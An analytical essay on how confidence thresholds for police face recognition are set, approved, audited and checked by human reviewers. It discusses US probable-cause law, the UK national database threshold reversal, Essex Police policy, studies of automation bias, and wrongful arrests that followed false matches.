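In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the US Supreme Court described probable cause for a search as a "fair probability" of finding evidence. If the standard is a probability, a calibrated score seems a natural way to meet it. A match that is right 95% of the time would be better evidence than much of what officers rely on now, and a defendant could at least check the figure.

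Expressing the legal standard as a number might make decisions more consistent. In a survey published in 1982 by the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff, US federal judges put probable cause at an average of about 45% and reasonable suspicion, the lower standard for a brief stop, at about 30%. Individual answers varied widely, so the same evidence could meet the standard in one courtroom and fail in another. Fan (2025) proposes updating probable cause for arrests that rest on big-data identifications, along with disclosure that lets defendants challenge those identifications.

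The Supreme Court has refused to define probable cause as a percentage. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), it called the standard "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Police had found cocaine in a car with three men, none of whom admitted owning it. The court upheld the arrest of one of them, reasoning that any or all of the three could have been involved. If only one was guilty and nothing distinguished them, the probability that the arrested man was guilty was one in three, so a fixed requirement of, say, 50% would be hard to reconcile with the case.

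The closest precedent for relying on a detector involves drug dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an alert from a dog that has performed reliably in controlled tests can establish probable cause, though the defendant may challenge the dog's record. Police could argue that courts should treat well-tested software the same way.

Drug-dog alerts are a poor comparison for face searches because the base rates differ. Suppose a dog alerts to 90% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without, so that an alert multiplies the odds that a car contains drugs by 18. If one in ten of the cars officers choose for a sniff contains drugs, 67% of alerts are right. If the dog sniffed every passing car and one in 1,000 contained drugs, fewer than 2% of alerts would be right. A face search of millions of photographs is much more like the second situation, because most people in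 the database have no connection with the crime.

A score that accounts for the base rate still reflects only the evidence the software had. Police arrested Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, over an attempt to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, about 300 miles away. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that a face recognition algorithm wrongly flagged him. Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) reports a 93% match. His arrest is one of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

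If the 93% had been a real probability and not a similarity score, the odds of guilt would have been about 13 to 1. But if only 2% of people who commit such a crime lived that far away, compared with 80% of innocent lookalikes in the database, his address would divide those odds by 40 and lower the probability to about 25%. US law expects officers to weigh all the circumstances they know, including those that point to innocence. A rule that treated any score above 90% as probable cause would let officers act on the score alone.

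Some legal philosophers object to relying on probabilities even when they are accurate. L. Jonathan Cohen imagined an event with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There is a 50.1% chance that a randomly chosen spectator didn't pay, yet it seems wrong to hold that person liable, since nothing sets them apart from those who paid. All evidence involves probabilities, so this objection can't rule out numbers altogether. It is weaker against a face match, which concerns the suspect's own face, than against a risk score based on how similar people behaved.

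The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. It allows AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat "solely" as a main element of the ban. A risk score that rests only on a person's profile is therefore unlawful even if it is 99%, while a less certain system that analyses evidence from a crime scene may be allowed.

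In Britain, an arresting officer must personally suspect the person, on reasonable grounds. In *O'Hara* (1997), the House of Lords held that an officer can rely on what colleagues say, but that a superior's bare order to arrest someone isn't enough. By the same reasoning, an instruction to arrest anyone who scores above 0.95 isn't enough either. An alert that shows both photographs and explains why police want the person gives the officer information to assess.

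Courts also review one arrest at a time, whereas a threshold applies to everyone the system scans. Ferguson (2021) distinguishes isolated errors from recurring ones when applying the Fourth Amendment to face recognition. An officer who misjudges one suspect makes an isolated error, but a threshold set too low for Black women will keep producing false matches for them. A judge reviewing a single warrant is unlikely to notice the pattern unless the application includes the error rate for that group.

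Numbers are therefore more useful as evidence than as a cut-off. A judge could consider the match's likelihood ratio, the size of the database and the quality of the image, alongside what police learned without the software. The prior odds are the hardest part, because an officer who wants the warrant has a reason to set them high. A judge who sees only a score of 93% can't check that choice and may assume that the suspect is probably guilty.

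## Who sets, approves and rechecks a threshold

The law rarely says what a confidence threshold should be, so the choice may fall to the vendor, the person running a search, a commander, a police force or a national body. Someone also has to recheck the threshold when the software or its use changes. Police chiefs set, changed and then restored a threshold for face searches of the Police National Database.

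### How police raised a threshold and lowered it again

Signs of bias in the database's face search go back at least to 2022. The Home Office had updated the algorithm the year before, and its tests found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches. They also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between ethnic groups.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that a National Physical Laboratory review had confirmed the facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policing nationally, ordered a higher threshold. This reduced the bias significantly, but it also cut the share of searches that returned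 any possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and police chiefs reversed the order the following month.

The drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many real leads the police lost, because a list that contains only wrong people also counts as a possible match. Suppose every list returned at the higher threshold contained the right person, and the lower threshold missed nobody. Of the people the police searched for who were in the database, the higher threshold might find 92% with photographs as clear as the laboratory's, but only half with blurred stills from security cameras.

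| Per 100 searches | If the higher threshold finds 92% | If it finds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for people who are in the database | 15.2 | 28 |
| Lists with the right person, higher threshold | 14 | 14 |
| Lists with the right person, lower threshold | 15.2 | 28 |
| Lists with only wrong people, lower threshold | 40.8 | 28 |

Going back to the lower threshold adds 34 lists without the right person for each extra list that includes them if the photographs are clear, and two if they are blurred. At 25,000 searches a month, police using the higher threshold would have lost about 300 real leads a month with clear photographs and 3,500 with blurred ones. They could have found out which figure was closer by checking where the old results had led in a few hundred of the searches that no longer returned anyone.

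In NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the police gave their reasons. They accepted that the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and gender, but said it "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". The Home Office again said that trained officers check every match.

Detectives on a murder inquiry might gladly work through 34 useless lists to find one killer. That supports a low threshold for murder inquiries, but police could have kept the higher one for less serious crimes.

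Pete Fussey, who had earlier reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that wrong matches also waste police time. His objection is strongest on who is harmed by the extra leads, because everyone may benefit from a solved crime but the additional wrong matches fall disproportionately on women, Black people and the young.

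The defence therefore depends on officers catching the wrong matches. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. DIGIT quotes police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, as saying the lack of proven harm was "more by luck than design".

A year later the police inspectorate, which the Home Office had asked to investigate, found weaknesses in the human checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some also acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. These findings don't prove that the reversal led to a wrongful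 arrest, but they weaken the main reason police gave for thinking it wouldn't.

### Who knew about the change

The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's later test. The Home Office said in its summary that it had acted on the findings by buying a new algorithm, and that police had reissued their training and guidance. It didn't mention that police had raised the threshold and then lowered it again, which journalists revealed about a week later.

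The data protection regulator, the ICO, also learned of the bias late, about 14 months after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it had heard of the bias only the week before. She called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

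Both the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell reporters the current threshold. This secrecy is hard to justify, because the Metropolitan Police and Essex Police publish their settings for live face recognition, and knowing the number would hardly help a suspect whose photograph is already in the database.

The Home Office expected the replacement algorithm to come into use in 2026, after operational tests early that year. But the inspectors' report of November 2026 still describes an algorithm that is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so the replacement had apparently not solved the problem by the time of their inspection.

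No single organisation was responsible for the whole arrangement. The Home Office bought the algorithm and commissioned the tests, the NPCC ordered the change of threshold, the College of Policing trained the users, and individual forces ran the searches. Each could reasonably say another was responsible. For example, a force could say it used the national setting, and the NPCC could say it had responded to what forces needed.

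### Who chooses the number

Vendors often choose the threshold first, by shipping software with a default. Amazon's Rekognition, a general-purpose image service, had a default similarity threshold of 80% for face matching. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used that setting to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for everyday uses, such as recognising friends on social media, but not for police. It first said it guided police to use at least 95%, then recommended 99%. When Amazon ran its own test at 99% with a much larger set of faces, the software wrongly matched no members of Congress.

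Amazon and its critics had debated thresholds of 80% and 99%, but Amazon's recommendation was not binding on police. In January 2019, a spokesman for its best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told Gizmodo that the office neither set nor used a confidence threshold. Deputies saw the five closest faces, however weak the resemblance.

When analysts choose from a list of possible face matches that includes low scores, they effectively set the threshold themselves. One analyst may dismiss a weak match that another would follow up, and neither records a cutoff that anyone could review later. A list can still be useful, because a trained person may recognise a scar that the algorithm ignores, even on a face with a low score. An agency that wants this flexibility could have analysts record which candidate they chose, its score and their reasons. It could then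 work out how low the chosen candidates' scores tend to be and how often analysts are right at those scores.

For live face recognition in England and Wales, an operational commander decides whether to deploy the cameras. Essex Police (2026) leaves that decision to a superintendent, or to an inspector if the case is urgent. The commander doesn't normally choose the threshold, because the force's policy already specifies 55. Officers may depart from the guidance for valid reasons if they document the decision and explain it in detail. A commander looking for someone who posed an immediate threat to life could presumably ask for a lower threshold this way.

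Essex Police chose the threshold of 55 after pausing deployments over possible bias. The force says it took advice from the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, a local ethics committee, the vendor and the NPCC's lead for face recognition. This was far more careful than its earlier reliance on a test of another company's software. Computer Weekly reported that critics had also accused the force of repeating the vendor's claims about low bias, and that the US standards body NIST had no information to support the accuracy figures the vendor cited.

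A national threshold spares each force the work of setting its own, but it can also let a force use a system without thinking about the system's errors. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland ran 3,813 face searches on the national database in 2023–24 without a policy of its own for them. The Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 that year. A single national threshold therefore affects many more people in some places than in others, and some forces may have no local rules for these searches.

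### What approval procedures cover

Chief constables in England and Wales direct their own forces and answer for what those forces do with personal data. In practice they delegate. The Essex policy sets out the steps before a live deployment:

1. An officer applies in writing, giving the purpose, place, time and make-up of the watchlist.
2. A superintendent considers whether the deployment is lawful, necessary and proportionate.
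3. The superintendent consults an officer of chief officer rank, who can challenge the plan but doesn't authorise it.
4. The superintendent tells the elected police, fire and crime commissioner for Essex.
5. During the deployment, another commander reviews whether it is still justified and can stop it at any time.

Each deployment record lists the threshold as the last of 14 items. The policy is unusually explicit because it also defines the term and instructs officers to set the number with care. But most of the procedure concerns whether to put cameras in a particular street, and a superintendent could follow every step without asking why the threshold is 55.

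Other published frameworks deal mainly with who may approve a system. The Policing Project, based at New York University's law school, argues for democratic approval before police use a technology, with the public and elected bodies given a chance to shape the rules. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, published principles in October 2025 that call for AI to be reliable, fair and democratically accountable. The Australian government's AI impact assessment has one official assess a proposed use and another approve it. Canada's directive, as first issued in 2019, required more senior approval for systems that could do more harm. The head of a department had to approve systems at the third of its four impact levels, and a committee of ministers those at the highest.

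Separating the assessor from the approver is useful because people who have spent months on a project tend to want it to go ahead. Elected bodies have a legitimacy that police commanders lack. But approving a system is different from approving its threshold. A city council might vote for face searches after seeing error rates at 0.90, and an administrator could later change the setting to 0.70 without asking the council again. According to the National Physical Laboratory's figures for the British database, almost no searches for people who aren't in the database return a false match at 0.90, but about a third do at 0.70.

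Councillors and ministers are well placed to decide how many innocent people the police may stop for each wanted person found, but not to pick a threshold like 0.85, which means nothing without the vendor's scale and test results. In a workable division of responsibility, elected officials would approve limits on errors, technical staff would find the threshold that meets them, and a named senior officer would sign for the result. If no threshold met the limits, the officer would have to go back to the elected body.

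### What an approval record needs

Someone has to write down the evidence and assumptions behind a threshold, because its quality depends on them. The published Essex documents record more of both than most, and they also show where gaps can remain.

| What to record | Why it matters | What Essex has published |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and scale | An update can change the scores | Tests of Corsight's Apollo 4; the policy gives the threshold as both 55 and .55 |
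| Test data | Results may not carry over to other cameras or crowds | Video from London and Cardiff, and a test in Chelmsford |
| Error rates by group | An average can hide a badly affected group | Results by sex and ethnic group |
| Costs assumed | They decide which trade-off is acceptable | Expert advice on the trade-off, with no stated costs |
| Reviewer capacity | Too many alerts lead to delays or hurried checks | A requirement for enough trained staff, with no maximum number of alerts |
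| Expiry date | It forces someone to look again | An annual review of the policy |
| Triggers for retesting | Conditions can change before the expiry date | New equipment, software or algorithms, or concerns after a deployment |

The threshold probably appears in two versions by mistake, but if an operator entered 0.55 in a system whose tested settings started at 45, almost every face might trigger an alert.

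The software version matters more. Corsight says it has improved its software since the laboratory tests, so a threshold of 55 on the street may not be equivalent to the 55 that was tested.

Essex does not say how it weighs false alerts against missed people, but its decisions imply a weighting. Suppose 10,000 people walk past the cameras, ten of them are on a watchlist of 18,000, and the laboratory's error rates apply. Using a threshold of 55 instead of 60 finds about 0.26 more wanted people and adds 1.25 false alerts, or roughly five for each extra person found. Lowering the threshold further to 51 would add about 14 for each extra person. Choosing 55 therefore implies that the force would accept about five false alerts to find one more wanted person, but not 14.

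That may be the right balance, but a resident may think five wrong alerts are too many, or a victim of crime may think 14 are acceptable, and neither can easily see from a threshold of 55 that this was the choice. If the record stated the choice in a sentence, they could see it, and the force could more easily notice when the balance has changed, for example because it has moved the cameras to a place with fewer wanted people.

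The record should also give the source of each limit, because a police force needs permission to exceed a legal limit but may have good reason to exceed a rule of thumb. The Essex policy describes its false alert rate as well below the "national and legal requirement" of one false alert per 1,000 faces. Elsewhere, it describes that figure as what operational experience suggests a force should achieve in most scenarios.

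An annual review is weaker than an expiry date. If the review is late, the old threshold stays in use, whereas an expired approval would stop the system, or switch it to a stricter setting, until someone renewed it. Stopping a system used to find missing children might do more harm than using a slightly outdated threshold, so a chief officer could sign a short emergency extension in such cases.

Essex's triggers for retesting are sensible but mostly concern the equipment. A force should also retest after a large increase in the watchlist, a move to a different kind of location or a wrongful stop, and whenever someone asks to raise or lower the threshold. On the national database, police chiefs raised the threshold because of a laboratory study, but complaints about too few leads were enough to lower it. If lowering it had required equally good evidence, forces would have had to show that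 the missing leads included the people they were looking for.

### Checking the outputs that nobody reviews

Once a threshold is in use, the agency gets most of its information from the cases people review, which are a poor guide to the rest. Suppose a number-plate system handles 10,000 readings a month, accepts the 9,000 with the highest scores and sends the other 1,000 to staff, who find that 20% are wrong. Then new cameras go up, and errors among the accepted readings rise from 1% to 3%, or from 90 a month to 270. If the reviewed readings are no worse than before, staff still find 20% wrong, and their results don't show the increase.

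A random sample of the accepted readings would reveal the change. If staff checked 300 a month, they would expect three errors before the new cameras and nine after. If they investigated whenever they found eight or more, they would have a false alarm in about one month in 90 and catch the problem in about two months out of three. The sample has to be random because staff who pick cases that look odd will find more errors but learn little about how common errors are.

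Checking an alert threshold requires sampling the outputs the software discards. For searches of stored photographs, police could use old cases in which other evidence, such as DNA, later identified the person. They could run the original picture again and see whether the search returns that person at the current threshold. They would have to leave out cases that face recognition had solved, because the right person must have scored above the threshold in those. Even then, solved cases may have clearer pictures than unsolved ones, so the test would probably make the search look somewhat better than it is.

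Live face recognition is harder to check, partly because of privacy rules. Under the Essex policy, the software immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert. The force deletes the data from alerts within 24 hours and most video within 31 days. These rules protect the public but leave few original images for a later auditor to examine.

Essex regularly runs the College of Policing's test at the start of a deployment, using a watchlist of volunteers. A single day's test with 20 volunteers is too small to reliably distinguish a system that finds 89% of people from one that finds 80%. The force can distinguish them by combining results from 22 deployments with 20 volunteers each, provided it doesn't keep using the same few people.

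The stage at which a force counts its errors also matters. The Essex policy separates the false alerts that the software produces from those that remain after an operator has dismissed the obvious ones. Suppose a software update raises the first number from 10 to 20, but operators become stricter and the second stays at six. A force that tracked only the second number would see no change, although it now relied much more on operators to catch the software's errors.

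Essex Police doesn't routinely record the ethnic group or sex of people on its watchlists, because it sees no policing need for the information. There is a privacy argument for that choice, but it removes a possible warning sign. If Black people made up 15% of a watchlist and 30% of the correct alerts, either a larger share of them walked past the cameras or the software was better at recognising them, and the force would know to run a test. Its review of past deployments found no disparity between groups after an alert, but the review can't show who passed the cameras without triggering one.

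### What the audits found

The ICO audited how five police forces in England and Wales, including South Wales, Gwent, Essex and Leicestershire, use face recognition. In Leicestershire, it examined searches of stored images because the force wasn't using live cameras at the time. The ICO published its overall findings on 18 August 2026. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO made 107 recommendations and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

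The forces met the expected standards in some areas but complied inconsistently overall. The regulator wanted clearer senior oversight and accountability, better training, and fuller records of the personal information forces use and its sources. It also told forces to check that their systems are accurate and to address unfairness and bias. A force can't explain its threshold well unless it can say who is responsible for the system and how accurate it is.

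Compliance was better for live face recognition than for searches of stored images, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (2026). One likely reason is that live cameras are visible. A force has to announce the deployment, put up signs and answer questions from people in the street. A search of stored images takes place in an office, and the people whose faces it compares normally never hear about it.

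The audits examine governance and do not assess the technology in detail (ICO, 2025). An auditor can therefore confirm that a force has a process for checking accuracy, but not that its threshold produces acceptable error rates. That takes a technical test, which police forces or the Home Office usually commission. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, has complained that police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework" (Biometric Update, *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*).

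The complaint is partly unfair, since the National Physical Laboratory and the University of Cambridge did the testing and published results that embarrassed those who paid for it. But police still decided what to do about the results and, for the national database, who to tell. The independent body the government proposed in November 2026 will have the same difficulty as the ICO unless forces must send it their test results and report every change of threshold.

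## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The Home Office and the police answer most criticism of face recognition by saying that a trained person checks every match. The value of that check depends on how well the person can tell strangers apart in photographs. Experiments have repeatedly found that people are worse at recognising strangers than friends and relatives, whom they recognise easily even in bad pictures. People tend to assume they are equally good at both.

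### How well people match unfamiliar faces

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on the task that a police face search creates. Participants saw a photograph and the eight most similar faces that passport-screening software had found, and had to pick out the same person or decide that nobody matched. With adult faces they were wrong more than half the time, and passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate but still made many mistakes. The ACLU's complaint in the Dillon case puts professional examiners' average error rate on simulated searches at about 30%.

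In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) used 20 pairs of photographs chosen to be difficult. Participants rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The scores are AUROCs, which measure how well these ratings separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

| Who judged the pairs | Median AUROC |
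|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers (trained for quicker comparisons) | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers (people with an unusual talent for faces) | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 0.96 |

The facial examiners could use their usual tools and had three months for the 20 pairs. An officer at a live deployment has seconds.

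A job title is a poor guide to how accurately someone will match faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them, and the officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to length of service. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) tested several short professional courses and found little evidence that they improved accuracy, though 93% of the trainees believed they had got better. A force should probably choose its reviewers by testing applicants, because it can't count on training to make them accurate.

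### What the software's verdict does to a reviewer

Those tests mostly measured people's judgement of the faces alone, but a police reviewer also knows that the software has found a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some pairs carried a label saying that a computer or another person had already judged them to be the same or different. The labels moved the ratings by a full step on the response scale. The effect was the same whether the label came from a computer or a person, although the volunteers said they trusted people less.

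The labels changed how much similarity volunteers needed to see before calling a pair a match, but didn't make them any worse at telling the pairs apart. In effect, each reviewer also has an alert threshold, which shifts depending on the software's result.

Suppose the resemblance a reviewer perceives follows one bell curve for pairs that show the same person and another for pairs that don't, with the peaks two standard deviations apart. That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, about as good as the median examiner above. With a cut-off halfway between the peaks, the reviewer accepts 84% of correct matches and 16% of wrong ones. If a "match" label lowers the cut-off by half a standard deviation, a reviewer who looks just as hard accepts 93% of correct matches and 31% of wrong ones, nearly twice as many wrong ones as before.

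A number can have the same effect as a label, and it looks more scientific. The ACLU argues in its complaint that an officer who sees a "93% match" cannot know what the 93 means. Withholding the number from officers can also cause harm. In a 2015 Jacksonville case described in the complaint, the algorithm assigned low confidence to its match with Willie Allen Lynch, but an analyst sent officers his photograph and criminal history and told them he was the likely offender.

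Reviewers also change correct outputs into wrong ones. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) showed 160 people pairs of faces along with the verdicts of a simulated system that was right 95% of the time. Most people did better with the system's help than without it, but participants were on average less accurate than the system alone because they overruled some of its correct verdicts and accepted some of its errors. A few participants got everything right.

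Automation bias also affects what people notice when the software gives no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without the aid missed about 3% of the same events. An officer waiting for an alert may likewise be worse at spotting a wanted person whom the cameras have missed.

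All these experiments resemble an alert threshold, where the reviewer sees what the software has picked out. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) tested a review threshold, using a system that looked for animals in wildlife camera photographs and passed the doubtful ones to people. The researchers varied whether people knew that the system had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. People were significantly more accurate when they knew that the system had deferred but didn't know what it had predicted, probably because knowing about the deferral prompts them to look carefully, while seeing the prediction gives them a hint that the system was unsure of. The result may not carry over to police work, since misidentifying an animal in these photographs harms nobody.

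### Why thresholds make review harder

A reviewer's overall accuracy can overstate their accuracy on the cases they are sent, because a review threshold selects the difficult ones. Suppose reviewers are right about 95% of clear images and 70% of poor ones, and the system receives 900 clear images and 100 poor ones. Across all 1,000 images, the reviewers would be right 92.5% of the time. If the threshold sends them only the poor images, they get 30% wrong, four times the 7.5% error rate for the full set. An agency can measure this lower accuracy only by testing reviewers on cases that fall below the threshold.

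The wrong matches that score above an alert threshold and reach an officer are mostly lookalikes, so they are harder for a person to reject than two random strangers would be. They may also be rare, which can make people more likely to miss them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found a similar effect with faces. People overlooked more mismatched pairs when 10% of pairs were mismatched than when 50% were, and giving them a second look or a chance to correct their answers didn't solve the problem.

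About one in 200 of London's alerts was wrong in 2024–25. An officer who reviewed 25 alerts per deployment, as many as there were in Brixton, would see a wrong one about once every eight deployments. Suppose this officer distinguishes faces as well as the reviewer in the bell-curve example and tries to be right as often as possible. Because there are 199 correct alerts for every wrong one, the officer would do best by accepting almost every alert, including 95% of the wrong ones. To reject 84% of the wrong ones, the officer would have to use the halfway cut-off, which would also reject 16% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 alerts, the officer would then reject about four wrong ones and 158 correct ones.

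Officers cannot remove this trade-off by concentrating harder. They need either to be better at telling faces apart or to have other evidence, such as the person's height, a tattoo or an identity document. On the street, officers can often get that evidence by talking to the person, but by then they have already stopped someone who may be innocent.

Time pressure leads to more errors. Fysh and Bindemann (2017) had people match faces while a display showed whether they were keeping up with a target, which ranged from ten seconds a pair down to two. The target at which accuracy began to fall varied between eight seconds and two. Separately, people became more inclined to answer "match" as the session went on. An agency that speeds up review to clear a backlog may therefore let through more wrong matches, and its records will show the shorter queue but not the errors.

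### What happens in police use

Fussey and Murray found that only eight of 42 matches in the Metropolitan Police's early trials were correct, but operators judged 26 of the 42 credible. If the 16 matches they dismissed were all wrong, the operators caught a little under half of the errors. In the year to September 2025, the force's cameras wrongly matched ten people, and officers left four of them alone. These numbers are small, but they suggest that review stops a substantial share of wrong matches before an officer approaches anyone, and also lets a substantial share through.

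For searches of stored images, the police inspectorate's November 2026 report found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, which is a more basic problem than poor perception. The report also found errors at the start of the process. According to Bot Mutiny, auditors found users who had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which makes a reliable match less likely. Training could fix some of this, since it is easier to teach someone what a match means than how to tell two strangers apart.

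The New York Police Department's policy requires a second member of the search team to look at a face recognition match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it. But about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches had no supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a face recognition vendor's summary of press reports on a city investigation. That figure doesn't cover the department's roughly 26,000 face searches in 2025, which came from another unit, the Facial Identification Section.

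The investigation's report, published on 17 November 2026, found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Supervisors couldn't have caught errors in the searches they didn't review, but this doesn't mean those searches produced more wrong matches.

### From a face match to an arrest

The New York Police Department says a match is never the sole cause for an arrest, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition*. In April 2025, its officers used face recognition while investigating an act of public lewdness and arrested Trevis Williams. Williams told CBS New York that he was 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody, and a court later dismissed the case. The Legal Aid Society, which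 represented him, told The Chief that it has seen seven such wrongful arrests in five years.

Police in Florida obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon's arrest using a facial recognition match and, as confirmation, the word of a restaurant employee who picked his photograph from a line-up, according to ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*. The match's 93% score came from FACES, a system that runs Idemia's algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

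The ACLU's complaint alleges that this witness hadn't seen the crime. It also alleges that a query of number-plate readers found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date, and that the investigating officer left this out of the warrant application. The police department's policy called face matches "strictly investigative leads" but didn't specify what officers had to do to confirm one.

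A line-up that follows a face search has another weakness besides the suspect's resemblance to the offender. Police choose the other photographs, known as fillers, to resemble the suspect, not the offender. The fillers are therefore likely to look less like the offender than the suspect does, and a witness with an accurate memory will pick the innocent suspect. According to the complaint, 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the US followed face matches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the software's lookalike from a set of photographs.

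Jalil Richardson, from North Carolina, is among the 15. The State Attorney's Office in Jacksonville said that an 85% face match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause in a car theft, according to Action News Jax. He spent more than 50 days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he produced time sheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina, Common Dreams reports. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office called face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox". The sheriff, T. K. Waters, had earlier said that if an officer offered a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office" (quoted from the Dillon lawsuit in Kiowa County Press' *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*). The case against Richardson had two witnesses as well as a face match, but it failed because the witnesses' evidence probably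 depended on the same resemblance.

Fifteen arrests can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many US arrests have followed a face match. Wrongful arrests also become public only if the person can prove innocence and finds a lawyer or a journalist. The cases do show that wrong matches have passed through several people in turn, including analysts, detectives, witnesses and judges.

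### The case against relying on human oversight

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that failures like these are predictable. His argument, in Green (2022), *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, runs as follows:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. Of 41 policy documents, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.
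2. This condition protects the public only if people can recognise a bad output and can give proper weight to whatever the algorithm leaves out.
3. People can't reliably do either.
4. The condition still makes everyone feel safer about flawed tools, and it moves the blame for errors from those who chose the tool to those who operate it.
5. Governments should therefore stop treating human oversight as a reason to permit an algorithm.

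For the third premise, Green cites research well beyond face matching. US judges often overrule risk assessments that recommend release, which raises detention rates. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. People who see a risk score give risk more weight relative to other considerations, usually without noticing. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

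Human reviewers are likely to miss errors because agencies buy software that they believe predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the original prediction. The instructions to reviewers can also contradict each other. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, but upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Showing a judge the score serves no purpose if it may never change a sentence.

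A case in Detroit illustrates the fourth premise. Police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The police chief said afterward that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a bad investigation, and the city disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had also acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they chose to use the software.

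Green's alternative, institutional oversight, has two stages. An agency must first justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and is reliable enough for the stakes. If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency must show that they can through experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body then reviews the justification and must give approval before the agency can use the algorithm. After launch, the agency must also monitor how staff respond, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green would ban police face recognition outright, because he thinks a more accurate version would still be unjust.

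### How far the argument holds

The third premise is too sweeping if it means that reviewers never help. Green himself cites an exception from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a fault made the county's risk tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they weren't just judging the tool's output. The safety staff who correctly cancelled the Kenwood alert could also see for themselves that the object was not a gun. Reviewers seem to do best when they have information of their own, and an officer comparing the same two photographs as the software has very little.

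Catching half the errors is much better than catching none if everything else stays the same. The fourth premise is that it won't, and the British national database supports this, since the promise of human checks was part of the defence for going back to a more biased threshold. If the promise of review persuades an agency to accept three times as many wrong matches and reviewers catch half of them, the public is worse off than it would have been with a stricter threshold and no review.

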